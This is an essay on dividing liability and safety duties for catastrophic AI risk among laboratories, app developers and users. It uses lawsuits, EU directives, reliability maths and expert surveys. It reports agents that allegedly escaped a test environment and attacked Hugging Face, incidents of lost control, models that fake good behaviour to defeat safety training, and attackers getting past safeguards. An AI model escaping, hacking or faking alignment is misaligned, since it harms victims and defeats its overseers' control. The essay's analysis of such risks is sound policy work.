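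California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to his complaint, about 700 agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days in July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but had publicly disclosed only 27.

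Besides deception, Bonta alleges a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the community shares. Officials have traditionally used this claim against problems like polluted water and blocked roads. It suits catastrophic risk better than an ordinary damages claim does, because the state can ask a judge to order a company to remove a danger before it causes a disaster. A judge would still need technical help to decide what OpenAI must do and check that it complied.

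The order would probably matter more than the fines, which are $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000. But it could, for example, count each misled customer as a separate violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which could be much more.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit singled it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. The company also said that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other laboratories do have the same problem, that is a reason for a rule that covers them too, but it is a weak defence for OpenAI, because a whole industry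 can be careless.

Neither group of cases will settle how to divide liability along a supply chain, because OpenAI held more than one role in each. It built ChatGPT and offered it to the public, and it trained and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A court will face the harder question of how to divide liability when a laboratory blames an app developer's instructions and the developer blames the laboratory's model.

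### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

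The European Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted new rules and the centre-right opposed them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly lets regulators fine companies, which doesn't compensate people who are hurt.

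The division isn't entirely along party lines. In an interview for Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, listed the German conservative Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

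The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give victims some of what the withdrawn proposal offered. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, replaces rules from 1985, and expressly covers software, including AI. A victim must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, a court can presume it once she shows that it is likely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale.

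Suppose the ordering agent buys a dangerous virus and a woman in Munich becomes ill. If the agent is defective, she can sue the app developer as its manufacturer. If the defect came from the model, she can also sue the laboratory as the manufacturer of a component. The fine-tuner may also be liable if it substantially modified the model, whether or not it crossed the AI Act's computation threshold. She can claim the full amount from any of the liable firms, and they can't escape liability by showing that an outsider's actions contributed to her illness.

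The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If the app developer had built its agent on a hobbyist's free model, it would have to pay for harm caused by the model's defects. The exemption protects volunteers and gives companies a reason to check what they download, but it also means that the person who published a dangerous model may owe nothing under the directive.

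The research company isn't a manufacturer, so the directive doesn't make it liable merely for using the agent. Victims would have to rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for deployers as an open legal question, but warn that firms may avoid using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. For the research company, ordinary negligence seems the better rule. The company can then avoid liability by checking orders sensibly, and the firms that designed the agent will pay for faults the company couldn't have found.

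Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose systems an agent damaged needs another legal basis. The directive also covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it usually excludes models still in testing. Hugging Face therefore probably could not have claimed against OpenAI under it. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

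## Do role-based duties lower the risk of catastrophe?

Liability can't make up for a million deaths, so dividing safety duties by role is worthwhile against catastrophes only if it makes them less likely. It probably makes catastrophic accidents less likely, but it does much less to stop a race between laboratories or a determined attacker who has downloaded a model.

### Five checks in a row

The case for role-based duties rests on each party knowing something the others don't. For example, the app developer sees the payments, and the research company knows whether any project needs the organism. If each party guards against the failures it understands best, it will catch some that the others would miss.

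Giving several parties a duty to check orders can also lower the risk, because one party may catch what another misses. Suppose each of the five parties checks for dangerous orders and misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, so that one party's miss makes another's no more likely, the chance that all five miss a given dangerous order is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. At 1,000 dangerous orders a year, one would get through every hundred years on average. Engineers call this use of multiple safeguards defence in depth, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a core principle of risk management.

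Now suppose that 1% of dangerous orders get past all five checks for a shared reason, perhaps because every party uses the same incomplete list of dangerous organisms. The chance that all five checks miss a dangerous order becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁵, or about 1 in 100, so about ten dangerous orders would get through every year.

| Number of checks | Orders missed if the checks are independent | Orders missed with a 1% shared flaw |
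|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |

With the shared flaw, the fourth and fifth checks add almost no protection. Making each check twice as good would still leave the failure rate at about 1 in 100, but halving the probability of the shared flaw would lower it to 1 in 200. In *SAGE*, a proposed system of controls for generative AI, Eslamimehr (2026) proves more generally that however many layers a company adds, it can't guarantee a failure rate below the probability of the flaw they share.

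Two checks can also tend to miss the same orders without sharing one obvious flaw. If each check misses 10% of orders and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then by Eslamimehr's formula 5.5% of orders get past both checks, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

Attackers make a shared flaw worse than these averages suggest, because once they find it, they can use it every time. They can also keep trying. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time.

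### Which safeguards fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making models safe with seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into laboratories' existing training: training on human ratings of the model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. The same five conditions could defeat all three, including a model that learns early on to fake good behaviour and one whose safety training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations. A laboratory that uses all three therefore has much less protection than it would if each were vulnerable to different conditions.

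Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is faking. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty, and may prevent emergent misalignment, which debate would not. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning rather than experiment, and it remains uncertain whether debate works in practice.

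A laboratory would apply all seven techniques in training, which is a good argument for giving other parties duties too. Neither the app developer's payment block nor the biosafety officer's signature depends on how the model was trained. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, explains that two protective systems are less likely to fail together if they measure different things or use different technologies and power supplies. Parties with different roles can get a similar benefit by checking different evidence.

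Firms in the supply chain lose much of the advantage of checking separately if each buys an AI filter to do the checking. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A firm that switches to a better filter may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes its suppliers also make.

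Combining several models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them a correct answer was available but lost the vote.

The app developer could hold an order if any one of its filters flags it, instead of requiring a majority. This would catch more dangerous orders but delay more harmless ones. If each of 15 filters independently flagged 2% of harmless orders, the developer would hold 26% of them. Recognising a dangerous order is a different task from answering a legal question, so firms would have to measure how often their own filters fail together.

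Adding people can create new risks. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that hiring more guards could make nuclear sites less secure, partly because any new guard might help the attackers. The same applies to a laboratory's model weights. If each organisation that holds a copy has a 2% chance of having it stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 2% with one holder and 18% with ten. Extra guards may also rely on one another, and Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, showed that this alone can make a system with more backups less reliable. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still make a plant much safer. For AI, it seems sensible to add parties who can stop an order and to limit the number who can copy the model.

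### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Whether another party helps depends on how everyone's efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explored this in 1983. If each resident of a low island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems that many people maintain, and distinguished three cases:

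- Total effort: safety depends on the sum of what everyone does.
- Weakest link: safety depends on whoever does least.
- Best shot: safety depends on whoever does most.

Independent checks on an order are a case of total effort, since each one reduces the risk that the others leave. A shared flaw can bring them closer to a case of best shot, in which only the best check matters because the weaker ones catch nothing it misses.

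Suppose a failure is certain if nobody does any safety work, and each unit of work costs $1 million and divides the remaining chance of failure by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*). A firm that would lose $20 million from a failure will work until the chance is 1 in 20, while a firm that would lose $5 million will stop at 1 in 5, because beyond those points further work would cost each firm more than it saves.

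Suppose the first firm is the laboratory and the second is the app developer. If total effort determines safety, the laboratory reduces the chance of failure to 5%, and the app developer does nothing because that risk is already low enough for it. If the weakest link determines safety, the app developer stops at 20%, and the laboratory has no reason to do more than match it. Adding a third firm that would lose only $2 million from a failure makes no difference in the first case but raises the chance of failure to 50% in the second.

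Varian finds that adding parties tends to make a system more reliable when safety depends on total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. A larger group is more likely to include someone very careful, but also someone very careless.

The two cases also need different laws. With total effort, the law can get the right amount of work by making the cheapest cost avoider pay for failures. With a weakest link, that generally isn't enough, and Varian recommends a standard of care that every party must meet. In the example, a standard that applied to both the laboratory and the app developer could reduce the chance of failure to 8%, the best level for the two of them together. That figure leaves out the public's losses, which would be far larger than either firm's in an epidemic.

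### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

Suppose the agent misreads a product code and orders a dangerous strain of bacteria by accident. Nobody is trying to get around the checks, and any of the five parties can stop the order. Safety depends on their combined effort, so role-based duties are most useful in cases like this. They are less useful when a fault in the model affects thousands of products on the same day, because every chain that uses the model has the same flaw. This is a further reason to give the laboratory that developed the model heavier duties than anyone else.

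Within one supply chain, preventing misuse also depends on the companies' total effort, but an attacker can choose among chains. If one company's product refuses to help with a virus, he can try another's. Safety then depends on the weakest link, and a careful firm may only send him to a careless one. Refusals still help somewhat, because each one delays him and gives someone a chance to report him.

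Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't correct or stop it. One careless laboratory would be enough to cause it. Several smaller incidents have already shown that it could happen inside a laboratory before any customer has access to the model, so the checks further downstream may never be applied.

Research on preventing loss of control is closer to best shot. If one laboratory discovered a dependable way to keep models under control and published it, every other laboratory could use it, but universal use would still depend on the least willing laboratory. Dung and Mai think that the techniques with the fewest weaknesses are also the most expensive, and that private laboratories are unlikely to adopt them for fear of falling behind. They suggest that publicly funded projects could be better placed to pursue them.

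| Route to catastrophe | Within one supply chain | Between supply chains |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Total effort | Mostly separate risks, unless the products share a model |
| Misuse | Total effort, as long as the attacker doesn't control the checks | Weakest link |
| Loss of control | Mostly up to the laboratory | Weakest link for caution, best shot for research |

### Whom do experts hold responsible?

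The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, suggests that experts would put most of the responsibility at the top of the chain. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Over three rounds from September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated how responsible seven kinds of party were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily responsible).

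The experts gave both developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. They rated users as moderately responsible at most, and gave people affected by AI who don't necessarily use it 2 to 3 for most risks. They also considered these last two groups the most vulnerable. The most responsible parties therefore have less to lose than users and affected people, which weakens their incentive to act.

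Some experts disagreed. One, commenting on discrimination by AI, thought that users should bear more responsibility than developers of general-purpose AI. This expert argued that if the law blamed knife makers for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives, and attackers would use clubs. The comparison works well for ordinary misuse, but nobody can kill a million people with a knife, and a developer can make its model refuse to help with viruses without making it useless for everything else.

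The ratings are opinions, and the experts didn't assess which safety measures work, so the ratings don't show that giving laboratories more duties would prevent a catastrophe. Only nine of the 227 experts who described their employer worked for a frontier AI company, so most of those who assigned responsibility to the laboratories would not have to carry it out. Each rating also combined obligation, capability and causal influence in one number. A government might get a 5 because it can pass laws, and a laboratory might get a 5 because it created the danger, but these different reasons for having a duty may call for different actions.

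The study gives a rough idea of how much the experts expected safety measures in general to help. They put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% under business as usual, and at 12% if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. For competition between AI developers, the figure fell from about 17% to 7%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Each expert had to imagine what the efforts would be, so the reductions can't be attributed to role-based duties.

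Saeri and colleagues also describe how the two most responsible groups could fail together. Competition puts careful laboratories at a disadvantage, and the same pressure tempts laboratories to lobby governments for weaker rules. Competition can therefore weaken both layers of protection at once. A regulator adds much less protection if it relaxes its rules just when laboratories start cutting corners.

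### Where role-based duties fail

People who want to start a pandemic will ignore their duties as users, but the other parties can still stop them by carrying out their own duties. This protection shrinks as the attackers take over more roles. Suppose again that five independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous orders. If the employee is malicious, four checks remain and 1 order in 10,000 gets through. If her whole company is malicious, three remain and 1 in 1,000 gets through. If the attackers also fine-tune the model and build the agent themselves, only the laboratory's check remains and 1 in 10 gets through.

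If attackers can download a model, they don't have to get past the laboratory that made it. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the think tank CFG, notes that nobody can contain such a model after its release.

A laboratory that withholds a dangerous ability may delay its spread only briefly if another laboratory publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. In November 2025 open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the gap was about three months by December 2026. A three-month delay is valuable if someone uses it, for example to improve screening at the companies that make DNA to order. Those companies are outside the AI supply chain, but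 they may be the last ones able to stop an attacker who has a downloaded model.

Competition between laboratories is a different kind of problem. Supply-chain duties cover what a laboratory owes its customers and the public when it releases a model. Its rivals are not part of that supply chain, so a laboratory could test its models, warn its customers and report its incidents while still pushing its rivals to move faster than they safely can.

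A laboratory also gains little safety by being careful alone. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model, and these risks are independent. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one laboratory halves its own risk, the total falls only to 9.1%, although that laboratory may have spent a great deal and fallen behind the other nine. If all ten halve their risk, the total falls to 4.9%. Each laboratory might therefore welcome a rule that binds all ten but still refuse to act first.

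### A common minimum

One reply is to combine role-based duties with a minimum that applies to everybody. Under that minimum, nobody may knowingly make a dangerous model publicly available, ignore a serious warning that they could easily pass on, or help someone cause mass deaths. The laboratory's tests, the app developer's payment block and the biosafety officer's signature would be required in addition to this minimum.

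The minimum duty won't persuade a malicious user, but it stops the people he deals with from using someone else's duty as an excuse. A supplier who suspects that an order is for a weapon can't fill it on the grounds that the laboratory should have screened the customer. The minimum would also bind people who aren't a laboratory, a company or anyone's customer, such as someone who strips the refusals from a downloaded model for fun and posts the result online. It can't bring back weights that people have already copied, so it has to apply before publication.

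How well a minimum standard addresses competition depends on how many laboratories it covers. Varian's result suggests that a common standard is the right kind of rule when safety depends on the weakest link. The economic model in which a weak rule for downstream firms backfires also supports requirements for both upstream and downstream firms. But if nine of the ten laboratories halve their risk and the tenth operates in a country without the rule, the total chance of catastrophe falls only to 5.4%. It would be higher if the tenth used its freedom from the rule to overtake the others.

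Only governments can extend a minimum that far, and most of them are outside the supply chain. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They concede that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact meaning. Even if they are right, a state could accept the obligation and do very little, and no world regulator exists to object. Their argument does show that the duty to control a race need not fall on the laboratories running it.

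A common minimum could also introduce a shared flaw. If the law required every firm to run the same approved test, firms might drop their other tests, and any danger the approved test missed would get past all of them. Regulators can reduce this risk by specifying what a firm must prevent and giving the firm some choice of method. They could also require at least one check in each chain that uses no AI model, such as a phone call from the supplier to the research company's biosafety officer.
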